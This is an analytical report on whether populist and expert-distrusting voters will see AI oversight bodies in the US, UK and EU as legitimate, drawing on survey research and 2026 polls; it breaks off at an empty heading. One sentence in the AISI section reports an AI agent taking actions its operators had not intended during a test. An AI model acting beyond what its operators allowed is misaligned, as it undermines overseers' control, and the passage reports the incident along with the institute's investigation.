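# Expert-Led AI Oversight and Voters Who Distrust Experts

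## The oversight bodies, the voters and the meaning of legitimacy

An AI oversight body is a public or independent organisation that tests, monitors or regulates advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each set one up since 2023, and a handful of private organisations do similar work. Most of the testers are specialists, such as machine-learning researchers, security engineers and biologists who can judge whether a system would help someone make a weapon. Voters don't elect these specialists, and few voters could check their work.

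In the same countries, many voters distrust scientific experts, public officials and technology companies. Distrust of technology companies is a reason to want AI oversight, but distrust of experts and officials is a reason to suspect the people who run it, and many voters distrust all three groups. It is therefore unclear whether these voters will see AI oversight as protection from an elite or as rule by one. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a survey study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argues that people who want oversight but distrust the institutions on offer may resist even technically sound rules.

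### Legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a body has the right to decide, so that they accept its decisions even when they dislike them. Acceptance despite dislike is the most important part of this definition because people also comply for other reasons. A driver who slows down only when she sees a police car gives no evidence that she considers speed limits legitimate, and neither does a company that follows a rule it would have followed anyway.

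Whether a body *deserves* acceptance is a separate question, which philosophers and lawyers try to settle by arguing about consent, competence and accountability rather than by polling. The public can reject an honest and capable agency, or accept a bad one for decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under current American policy one official both sets the standard for a government test of AI models and rules on which models meet it, which leaves nobody outside to catch mistakes. This objection is about whether the arrangement deserves acceptance, so it would hold even if every American voter trusted the official.

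Acceptance can come from having a say in decisions (input legitimacy) or from good results (output legitimacy), a distinction the political scientist Fritz Scharpf popularized in his work on the European Union. Supporters of a losing candidate for mayor show the first kind when they pay the taxes the winner sets, because they had their vote and will get another. A simple example of the second kind is the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose work ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares to AI testing. The agency's engineers are unelected, but they drive cars with dummies in them into walls, and the agency sets national standards and shares the crash data so that drivers can look up the results.

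AI testers are at a disadvantage on both counts. They are not elected, and the public rarely sees their best work, because when a tester finds a dangerous capability and the developer fixes it before release, nothing visible happens. An oversight body can partly make up for this by publishing what it finds, so what follows pays close attention to which bodies publish and which have stopped.

### Populism and technocracy

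Populist attitudes, which researchers measure with surveys, are the belief that politics is a conflict between a good people and a corrupt elite, and that the people's will should prevail. People on the left and the right can hold them, since the elite can be bankers, professors, civil servants or the owners of technology companies. Technocratic attitudes are the belief that people with specialist knowledge make better decisions than politicians. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists expressed the technocratic hope when she told the Associated Press that AI policy needs "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who will serve the public.

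Populism and technocracy give opposite answers to the question of who should decide, but they share a dislike of ordinary party politics, as the political scientist Daniele Caramani has argued at length. Party politics assumes that a society contains groups with conflicting interests. Parties represent some of those groups against others, bargain, and change places after elections, and no party has to claim that it has the one right answer for everybody. Populists and technocrats both think there is such an answer and that bargaining between parties gets in its way. Populists look for it in the will of the people, while technocrats look for it in evidence and training.

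A voter who despises politicians does not necessarily despise the technical bodies that oversee AI, and may even prefer them as fellow outsiders, at least until the experts overrule something the majority wants. The usual defence of an expert body is that it keeps politics out of the decision. This will please a technocratic voter but may alarm a populist one, who can reasonably take it as a promise to keep voters out of the decision.

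### The bodies as they stand in late 2026

The American body has had three names since 2023. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. President Trump then ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026), and the body's official page now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards arm.

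CAISI has no power to compel anyone. NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In June 2026, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing both before and after a model's release. The Commerce Department employs CAISI's staff, and the administration of the day controls the director's job, which has not stayed filled for long. In April, one director left within days of starting. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has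 run the centre alongside his own institute ever since.

The centre formally answers to the Commerce Department but may in practice answer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not respond to specific questions, so the claim needs some caution. Critics quoted in the same ABC News report fear that politicians could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Guidance still comes out, and NIST is taking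 public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it.

CAISSI is not the only American overseer, and may not be the main one. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, sets a classified standard for the hacking abilities of AI models and decides which models reach it. Participation is again voluntary, and developers who take part give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it even to selected partners. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). A new Super Intelligence Force sits above these arrangements and coordinates federal policy. *Trump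 announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names the Director of National Intelligence as its head and the vice president and treasury secretary among its members. Voters will struggle to find out who is in charge of AI safety in America.

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) is larger and steadier. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, traces it to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and says its job is to study what the most advanced systems can do, work with developers on security before release, and supply the government with independent evidence. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by the same minister, says the institute has over a hundred technical experts and calls it part of the British state. That description is accurate, and it qualifies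 any claim that the institute is independent. Ministers are also closely associated with its senior appointments. The government announced its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, in the names of the Prime Minister and the AI minister, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026), and Leung also advises the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce.

AISI answers to ministers and through them to Parliament. Its original home, the science and technology department, merged with the business and trade department in July 2026 under a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). The institute continued, and it has direct access to the Prime Minister. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham (AI Security Institute, 2026), and his office published the letter the next day. During one of AISI's own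 tests that summer, an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, took actions its operators had not intended. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results.

AISI lacks legal force and can test models only because developers let it. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised only to consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Later that month, Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reported that the government had proposed a clause giving it wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes a clause like this, British voters will for the first time have an AI regulator that can compel companies to comply.

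The EU already has an AI oversight body, the AI Office, which is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission hires the office's staff as it hires other officials. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to act through the office to enforce the parts of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can appeal to the EU's court. The office answers to the commissioners, whom national governments nominate and whom the European Parliament can dismiss as a body, so it is accountable to voters, but only indirectly. Politicians are meanwhile loosening other parts of the AI Act. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi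 and Buzzelli, 2026) notes that the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postpones several duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants.

The remaining oversight bodies are private evaluators. METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' claims about safety. It chooses its own staff and answers to its board and, more loosely, to its donors. It cannot compel developers to do anything and sees only what they agree to show it. Such groups may soon matter more, since Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for placing outside evaluators inside the leading developers. For a distrustful voter, METR has the advantage of being independent of the government, but elections give voters no control over it.

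### Two kinds of capture

Opponents of AI oversight often complain of capture, which can mean two things. Elite capture occurs when a privileged group controls a public institution for its own ends. The group might be a political circle, a profession, or a network of people who went to the same universities and take money from the same foundations. Regulatory capture is the form of elite capture in which the regulated industry steers its regulator.

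It helps to distinguish industry influence over a regulator from control by a small clique, because reducing one can worsen the other. A government worried about industry influence may ban staff from moving between companies and the regulator, and then find that the only qualified people left come from a few academic departments. The ban makes the regulator safer from industry but easier to accuse of being run by a clique.

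CAISI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether industry has captured an oversight body. Its official duties include testing American companies' products and also guarding those companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. OpenAI, whose models any American tester would want to examine, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company could be cultivating a friendly examiner, or it could be open to scrutiny, since a company that wanted none would be unlikely to ask for a better-funded examiner. Evidence of capture has to come from what a body does when the industry's interest and the public's diverge, and outsiders can see little of that when reports are unpublished.

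### Four signs that a body has kept its legitimacy

Belief is hard to observe directly, especially over decades. Four things anyone can look up give a fair idea of whether a body has kept its legitimacy with voters inclined to distrust it, though each can mislead.

A small partisan gap in trust is the easiest to find. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of each party's supporters who trust an agency, so if 70 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans trust it, the gap is 30 points. A small gap counts in a body's favour only when trust is reasonably high on both sides. Supporters of the two parties can also agree because neither group trusts the agency or because hardly anyone has heard of it, which is a real possibility for an office with a budget of $10 million a year.

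Compliance with unwelcome decisions is the measure closest to the definition of perceived legitimacy. The best evidence comes from cases where people had a motive to disobey and a decent chance of getting away with it. A company that pays a fine of 3 per cent of turnover may be doing so out of fear of a larger one. Neither CAISI nor AISI has yet produced a case of compliance with an unwelcome decision, because a developer that dislikes a voluntary agreement can decline to sign it.

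Surviving a change of government shows that a body is accepted beyond the party that created it. AISI started under a Conservative government and has continued under two Labour prime ministers. The American centre still exists as an office, but with a new name, a new mandate and no permanent head. Oversight bodies should be judged by whether they keep their functions and their freedom to publish when their founders lose power.

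The last sign is that there have been few serious attempts to abolish it. An attempt is serious if a party leadership, a minister or a committee chair backs it, since in most legislatures a single member can propose to abolish almost anything. A lack of attempts is weak evidence when a body has no power, because nobody gains much by getting rid of it. Of the bodies described here, the EU AI Office has the powers most likely to provoke opposition, and it has held them for only four months.

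## Research on populist attitudes and distrust of experts

Distrustful voters may see an AI oversight body as rule by an elite, depending partly on whom they count as the elite. Researchers have measured hostility to elites in surveys for well over a decade, but they wrote most of their questions with politicians in mind. Fewer studies cover attitudes to scientists and other experts. People who are hostile to politicians tend to be hostile to experts in some of these studies and enthusiastic about experts in others. Much of the difference comes from how researchers ask the question and who is in government at the time.

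### How surveys measure populist attitudes

In *How populist are the people*, Akkerman, Mudde and Zaslove (2014) wrote the questionnaire that most researchers still start from. They proposed eight statements and kept six for the final scale. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One is "The people, and not politicians, should make our most important policy decisions." Others are that elected officials talk too much and do too little, that compromise in politics means selling out one's principles, and that an ordinary citizen would make a better representative than a specialised politician. In their Dutch survey, people with high scores were more likely to prefer the country's populist parties, both left and right.

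None of the six statements mentions scientists, civil servants or companies. Akkerman and colleagues asked about experts only in a separate measure of "elitist" attitudes, which included the idea that the country would be better governed if independent experts made the important decisions. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the most widely used measure of populism alone whether a respondent would object to an office staffed by machine-learning researchers.

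The statements are also rather easy to agree with. Many people who have never voted for a populist think politicians talk too much. Van Hauwaert et al. (2018), in *Public opinion surveys*, reviewed the existing questionnaires and found that they distinguish well between people in the middle of the range but poorly between strong populists and very strong ones. A study that reports "high populism" among a third of voters may be measuring ordinary complaints about politicians.

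How researchers combine the answers matters even more. In the usual theory, populism has three components, and a person needs all of them to be a populist: hostility to elites, the belief that the people should rule, and a view of politics as a struggle between good and evil. Yet most studies average the answers or use factor analysis, a statistical technique that also lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen (2020), in *When the Whole Is Greater than the Sum of Its Parts*, objected that this contradicts the theory. Someone who scores 5, 5 and 1 on the three components has a mean of 3.67, which is in the populist half of a five-point scale. If the score is instead the lowest of the three, as the theory implies, it is 1, and the same person is not a populist.

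The choice of method matters because averaging ignores which component has the 1. Suppose a respondent is furious with politicians, sees politics as good against evil, and thinks ordinary people have no business running anything. Averaging would classify this person as a populist, although the respondent is much closer to a technocrat and might gladly hand AI policy to a panel of engineers. A survey that averages can thus mix people who would welcome an expert body with people who would resent it, so that populism seems to make little difference. Using the minimum has a drawback too, because it depends entirely on a person's lowest score, and a single misread question can turn a populist into a non-populist. It is still the better choice for identifying who would reject experts.

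### Voters who prefer experts to politicians

In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, Bertsou and Caramani (2022) built a comparable scale for technocratic attitudes, also with three components, and used it in nine European democracies. Respondents say whether social problems call for expertise and scientific evidence, whether leaders should be more capable than ordinary citizens, and whether parties and politicians do more harm than good. They then sorted people by their pattern of answers and separated a technocratic group from a populist group and from one content with party politics.

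The last component, hostility to parties, would fit in a populism questionnaire. A populist can also agree that a hard problem needs someone who understands it, without thinking that this person is entitled to rule. Many populists could therefore accept an AI oversight body's claim to technical competence. The body is more likely to lose their support if it suggests that the public is too ignorant to have a view.

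American evidence for this overlap is older than either scale. *Stealth Democracy* (2002), by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, draws on focus groups and a 1998 national survey. About three in ten Americans agreed that government would run better if it left decisions to unelected, independent experts, and about as many agreed when the question was about successful business people. Close to half agreed with at least one of these statements. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that most Americans, rather than having a passion for expertise, have few strong opinions on policy, dislike watching politicians argue, and would like someone else to take care of government so long as that person gains nothing from it. They called this preference "stealth democracy" because people want to know that they could hold decision-makers to account but would rather not have to.

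If they are right, distrustful voters care less about whether AI testers are elected than about whether they profit from their decisions. These voters would object more to a tester who owns shares in the company under test than to one with a doctorate. Well-known critics of the theory include Neblo and colleagues (2010). In *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?*, they offered Americans the chance to discuss policy with their member of Congress, and people put off by ordinary party politics were the most interested. This suggests that many stealth democrats have never been offered a worthwhile way to take part, and that their support for unelected experts could fade if they were. The 1998 questions were also hypothetical, and it is easier to approve of independent experts in general than of a particular panel that has just blocked a product or closed a plant.

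### Distrust of experts as a separate attitude

Some people mistrust intellectuals and experts whatever the subject, an attitude the political scientist Eric Merkley calls anti-intellectualism. His paper *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus* (2020) uses the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, and a new survey of 3,600 Americans recruited online. Merkley found that people with more of this mistrust were more likely to reject scientific positions on climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified food and water fluoridation. The link was stronger among people who follow politics closely. Partisanship can't be the whole explanation, because fluoridation and genetically modified food do not divide Americans neatly by party.

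Merkley also ran an experiment in which some respondents, chosen at random, learned what most experts believe about an issue. Respondents with strong anti-intellectual views moved further away from the experts. Others read populist rhetoric first, which made anti-intellectual respondents more resistant to the expert view even when the rhetoric had nothing to do with experts. A politician's speech attacking bankers may therefore make anti-intellectual voters more resistant to AI testers' findings, even if the speech never mentions AI.

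The study is a limited guide to oversight bodies. It examines whether people accept a factual claim, and someone can doubt that fluoride is safe while still accepting that the water authority has the right to add it. Scientists also largely agree on the topics Merkley chose. AI researchers disagree in public about how dangerous their systems are, so a voter who is suspicious of experts can usually find some to agree with.

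Mede and Schäfer (2020), in *Science-Related Populism*, proposed a theory of this hostility. In their version of populism, the people's enemy is an academic elite rather than politicians. The two sides disagree about who should decide what scientists study and how society uses the results. They also disagree about whether knowledge should come from common sense and personal experience or from laboratory methods. Both disagreements could arise over AI. A parent who thinks a chatbot has harmed her child may be told that the model passed its safety evaluation. She may object that the testers never asked about harm to children, or she may reject the idea that a test is a better guide than her own experience. An agency can answer the first objection by letting the public help choose what it tests, but the second is much harder to answer by changing procedures.

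In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), Cologna and colleagues found that people who held science-related populist beliefs trusted scientists less. The link between political orientation and trust was less consistent, and conservatives trusted scientists less than liberals did in some countries and more in others. Distrust of science on the American right therefore reflects American politics more than conservatism in general.

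In a German experiment, Zillich and colleagues (2024) told respondents about researchers who had deceived their test subjects and never explained the deception afterwards. Trust fell most among people with *few* populist beliefs about science, probably because the others had expected little from the start. If the same pattern held for an AI oversight body caught misleading the public, it would lose the most trust among its supporters.

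### Which elite populist voters mean

Research so far suggests that distrust of politicians and distrust of experts are related but separate attitudes. Several studies have tried to divide populist attitudes further. *To whom are the people opposed* distinguishes hostility towards elites from hostility towards other groups in society, whom respondents may blame for taking what belongs to ordinary citizens. Only hostility towards elites is obviously relevant to an AI agency. A voter who is mostly angry about immigration may score high on some populism scales but have no particular opinion about technical regulators.

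*Anti-establishment versus authoritarian populists and support for the strong(wo)man* (2025) reports a survey in nine countries, in each of which the answers fell into two clusters. Anti-establishment populism combines hostility to elites with the belief that the people should rule. Authoritarian populism combines majority rule, exclusive nationalism, support for a strong leader and elitism. So some people whom journalists would call populists don't object to rule by a small group, as long as they approve of who is in it. Authoritarian attitudes were the main driver of support for right-wing populist leaders in Italy, Hungary, Poland, Spain, Brazil and Argentina. Anti-establishment attitudes drove it in France and Canada. Neither kind had a significant effect in the United States, so European findings may not apply there.

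The two kinds of populist would probably want different things from an AI agency, although the survey included no questions about one. Anti-establishment populists have reason to dislike an agency that is not accountable to anyone they elected. Authoritarian populists might not mind that, but they might object if the agency's independence let it defy a leader they support. Moving an oversight body closer to the president, as the White House reportedly has with the American centre, could reassure authoritarian populists and alarm anti-establishment ones.

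The standard scales work poorly when populists are in power. *How populist attitudes scales fail to capture support for populists in power* (Jungkunz, Fahey and Hino, 2021) uses surveys from 30 countries in Asia, Europe and the Americas, carried out from 2016 to 2020. People with high scores were more likely to vote for populist parties in opposition, as the theory predicts, but the scales failed to explain who voted for populists in government. Jungkunz and colleagues argue that the scales take "the elite" to mean politicians. Once a voter's own side is in office, they no longer agree that politicians ignore the people, so they score as non-populist, though they may still be hostile to elites. The standard questions do not cover the other groups that populists in office tend to attack, such as journalists, academics and other experts, bureaucrats and business leaders. Jair Bolsonaro, for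 example, attacked health experts while he was president of Brazil.

This is the most important finding in the measurement literature for AI oversight, because an AI agency consists almost entirely of the elites that the scales leave out. In a country where populists govern, a researcher using a standard questionnaire could find little populism among the government's voters and conclude that they trust experts, when they may distrust them. Cinar and Kose (2025) provide some direct evidence of this distrust. In nine countries whose governments hold elections but tilt them heavily in their own favour, they found that supporters of populist parties were more sceptical of science than other citizens.

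Populist voters also tend to trust the state more when populists are in government. Bushuieva (2025), in *Understanding the Relationship Between Political Trust and Populism*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, compared voters in 26 European countries between 2020 and 2022. In the 18 countries where populists were outside government, their voters' trust in parliament, the courts and political parties was more than one point lower on an 11-point scale than other people's. In the eight where populists held cabinet seats, their voters trusted these institutions slightly more than other people did. The number of cabinet seats made no consistent difference. A comparison between countries at one time cannot prove that winning office caused the difference. The thesis also did not measure trust in expert agencies, though American trust in agencies shifts when the presidency changes hands.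 The pattern suggests that some populist distrust is closer to ordinary partisanship than to a settled belief that institutions are corrupt.

### The two closest tests on AI

Very few surveys have included both a populism scale and questions about AI regulation. Two recent studies, one Spanish and one British, come closest, but neither includes a populism scale. For now, claims about how populist voters feel about AI oversight rest on studies of other subjects or on rough substitutes for such a scale.

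In *Citizens’ Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain*, Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,269 Spanish adults online in April 2025, with quotas for sex, age and education. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated their support for regulating AI to prevent social, economic and ethical risks. The average was 6.88. Almost a third chose 10, and about one in twenty chose 0. Miranda Olivares and colleagues then used a linear regression to estimate how support changes with each attitude while the others stay fixed, and a second model to compare opponents, neutral respondents and supporters.

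The most relevant result comes from a question in which respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how far they would prefer experts to take decisions in the government's place, using the experts' own judgement of the country's interests. Each step towards agreement went with 0.139 points more support for AI regulation, a difference of about 0.8 points out of 10 between the two ends of the scale. The effect is modest but reasonably secure, at three times its standard error. The second model gives a consistent result, with people who preferred experts less likely to oppose regulation and less likely to be neutral. Some other results are weaker than the article implies, because the significance markers in its main table do not match their key. Trust in the European Parliament, for instance, is significant at the 5 per cent level, not the 1 per cent level that the text gives.

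The strongest predictor of Spaniards' support for AI regulation in the model was their support for state intervention in general. Miranda Olivares and colleagues measured this with an index of three questions, on the government's duty to provide a livelihood for everyone, on climate laws and on rent control. Once the index was included, where people placed themselves between left and right made no significant difference. This is good evidence against the idea that voters judge AI bodies mainly by their expertise, since much of the support seems to come from a general view of what the state is for.

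Trust in politicians had a more complicated role. People who felt close to the EU's values and trusted its parliament were more supportive of regulation, but trust in the Spanish parliament and satisfaction with the Spanish government had no clear effect. People who thought politicians incompetent were, if anything, slightly more supportive, although that result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. By contrast, in an earlier study, *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and citizens' regulatory preferences*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2023) found that people with low trust in political institutions leaned towards voluntary rules or none. One possible reason for the difference is that Spaniards who have lost faith in their own government can look to the EU, which had already passed its AI Act when the Spanish survey took place. Voters in a country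 without such a second authority may conclude that nobody is fit to regulate.

The researchers expected people with authoritarian views to want more regulation, because Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, had found that pattern in Britain. In Spain such people wanted less. But the two studies measured different things. The Spanish question was whether an authoritarian government may sometimes be preferable to a democratic one. The British scale is mostly about social order, such as obedience, traditional values and tougher sentences for criminals, and people who value social order may want strict rules for AI without wanting an authoritarian government. The Spanish result is also weak evidence, because the effect is small and disappears in the second model. It is still worth following up, since authoritarian attitudes drive support for the populist right in Spain.

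Miranda Olivares and colleagues conclude that AI regulation in Spain gains legitimacy as a technocratic policy. Their data support a narrower claim about whether people want AI regulated. Respondents were not asked who should regulate it or whether they would accept a regulator's decision they disliked, so even those who want strict rules may resent the people who write them.

The British study, *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), did ask about particular institutions. It introduced the label "Alarmed Populists" for about a fifth of British adults. Diffusion, a research organisation that Stone directs, first published the report. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in November and December 2025. Stone then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer in similar ways, and found six "mindsets". He also held five focus groups in April 2026. Philanthropic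 donors paid for the work, and much of the report advises campaigners and politicians who want stronger AI rules, so its recommendations warrant more caution than its figures.

Alarmed Populists are older than average and more often women. Ninety-seven per cent are concerned about AI's future, 89 per cent think it is moving too fast, and 3 per cent trust the government to control it. These extreme figures are partly a product of the method, because Stone grouped people by their attitudes to AI, including concern, trust and the pace of change. "Populist" is Stone's description, and no question tested whether these people think the will of the people should prevail over a corrupt elite, although 88 per cent expect AI to benefit mainly the wealthy. They are also politically divided, with 28 per cent intending to vote Green and 25 per cent for Reform UK, the right-wing populist party. Support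 for Reform was much higher, at 40 per cent, among the group that Stone calls Disengaged Traditionalists.

Their opinions of institutions are more informative. The table gives each group's net favourability, the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one.

| Mindset in Stone's survey | Share of adults | Want strong AI laws | Independent regulators | AI Security Institute | AI companies |
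|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 69% | +37 | +27 | +47 |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 74% | +34 | +18 | +37 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 94% | +44 | −2 | −49 |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 73% | +7 | −22 | −38 |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 90% | +21 | −23 | −40 |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 96% | +13 | −33 | −73 |

The Alarmed Populists dislike nearly every organisation in the survey, but the exceptions suggest that distrust of elites is not a single attitude. Business lobby groups score −57 with them, the BBC −21 and the police −11, while independent regulators score +13, the same as civil liberties groups and slightly below trade unions. These voters seem to make an exception for organisations they think exist to stand up to the powerful. Many are also politically active, unlike citizens who would rather leave government to others. Fifty-seven per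 cent had signed a petition in the past year and roughly a quarter had contacted their MP.

That exception does not extend to the AI Security Institute. Stone attributes its poor national score to obscurity, since 54 per cent of all respondents had no opinion of it, and recommends that campaigners talk instead about an "independent watchdog" with legal powers. Part of the large gap between +13 and −33 may come from how the question was asked. Respondents asked about "independent regulators" can think of whichever regulator they like best, whereas the institute is a specific body with "AI" in its name, and people who know nothing else about it may be reacting to that. The figures do not show that the same voters would still like an independent AI regulator once it had a name and a chief executive and had made some unpopular decisions.

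## Polls on AI regulation and on who should regulate

Most American voters want more regulation of AI, and in most polls so do most Republicans. Universities, news organisations and campaign groups have all found this. Voters are much more divided about who should do the regulating, and pollsters have asked that question in such different ways that the answers are hard to compare.

### How many voters want more regulation

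The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Sixty-five per cent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26 per cent "about the right amount" and 8 per cent "too much". The share who said "too little" was 77 per cent among Democrats, 72 per cent among independents and 53 per cent among Republicans. The Center's *AI Topline* lists 519 Republicans in the sample, which implies a margin of error of between five and six points, so the true Republican figure could be somewhat under half. Even so, the Republican result is surprising because their own party held the presidency.

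Fox News polled 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May. As Balara reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 77 per cent thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Asked which should be the priority for that regulation, 80 per cent chose protecting the public interest over promoting innovation. The parties differed little on this question, with 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans choosing the public interest.

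By October the numbers were a little higher. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 per cent wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74 per cent among Democrats, 61 per cent among Republicans and 56 per cent among independents. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messages, so it has a reason to emphasise results like these, but its Republican figure is close to other pollsters' figures.

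*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), from the University of Southern California, reports a higher Republican figure than Annenberg's 53 per cent. In its October survey of 2,980 people, 86 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The gap between the two Republican figures is not reliable evidence that Republicans changed their minds over the summer, when AI agents broke into several companies' systems, because the surveys used different panels and sorted independents differently. Navigator's trend is better evidence of a change because the same pollster measured it both times, and it shows a rise of only six points among all respondents since December 2025.

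The partisan gap in these polls ranges from six points in Fox's to 24 in the Annenberg survey. Much of this variation probably comes from whether the question brings in the government's record. A question about whether the government has done too little is partly about the Trump administration, which Democrats are more willing to criticise than Republicans are. Fox asked only what regulation should be for, and few people in either party would say it shouldn't protect the public.

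Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,840 registered voters about regulating several industries. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans and 65 per cent of Democrats wanted "significant" government regulation of AI. Pharmaceuticals were the only other industry in the survey for which a Republican majority wanted this, so Republicans' answers on AI do not simply reflect support for regulation in general. Support was higher, at 71 per cent, among people who vote in primary elections, the voters whom politicians in safe seats have most reason to fear.

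In two 2025 polls, majorities of Democrats and Republicans favoured regulating AI even when pollsters mentioned possible drawbacks. In the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI that Congress was then considering. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly.

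### Whether AI is moving too fast

Republican opinion looks much less settled when pollsters ask how fast AI is moving. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, each worded differently.

| Poll | Dates (2026) and sample | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving "too quickly" | 59% | 64% | 60% | 54% |
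| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | US AI companies should stop or slow down development | 55% | 68% | 58% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | US AI companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | not published | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing "too fast" | 64% | 76% | counted with parties | 54% |
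| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing "too quickly" | 71% | 82% | 74% | 59% |

In *The Economist*'s poll, 59 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, but in the CBS poll only 41 per cent of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down. YouGov carried out both polls, about two weeks apart. Both came after President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, so his statements cannot easily explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that *The Economist* asked for an opinion about AI, whereas CBS asked what American companies should do. A Republican can consistently think that AI is moving too fast and that American companies should keep going. Respondents to the CBS question may have been thinking of China catching up, or of their pension funds.

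The change of wording affected all three groups. Between the two polls the figure was 18 points lower for Republicans, 16 lower for independents and 14 lower for Democrats. All three groups seem more willing to say AI is moving too fast than to support slowing it down. Republicans get the attention because they started closer to 50 per cent, so the drop turned their majority into a minority. Both "most Republicans think AI is moving too fast" and "most Republicans oppose slowing AI down" are fair headlines, and campaigners on each side can choose the one they prefer.

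Quinnipiac's result matters more for oversight bodies. Like CBS, Quinnipiac asked what American companies should do, but its options to stop or slow down included the condition "until their safety can be evaluated". Seventy-seven per cent chose one of those options, compared with 55 per cent in the CBS poll a week earlier. Some of the difference may come from the pollsters' methods, but it still suggests that many people who would not otherwise support a slowdown would support one that allowed time for safety tests. Quinnipiac published no party figures for the question, so it is not clear how many of these people are Republicans.

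### The parties and the AI companies

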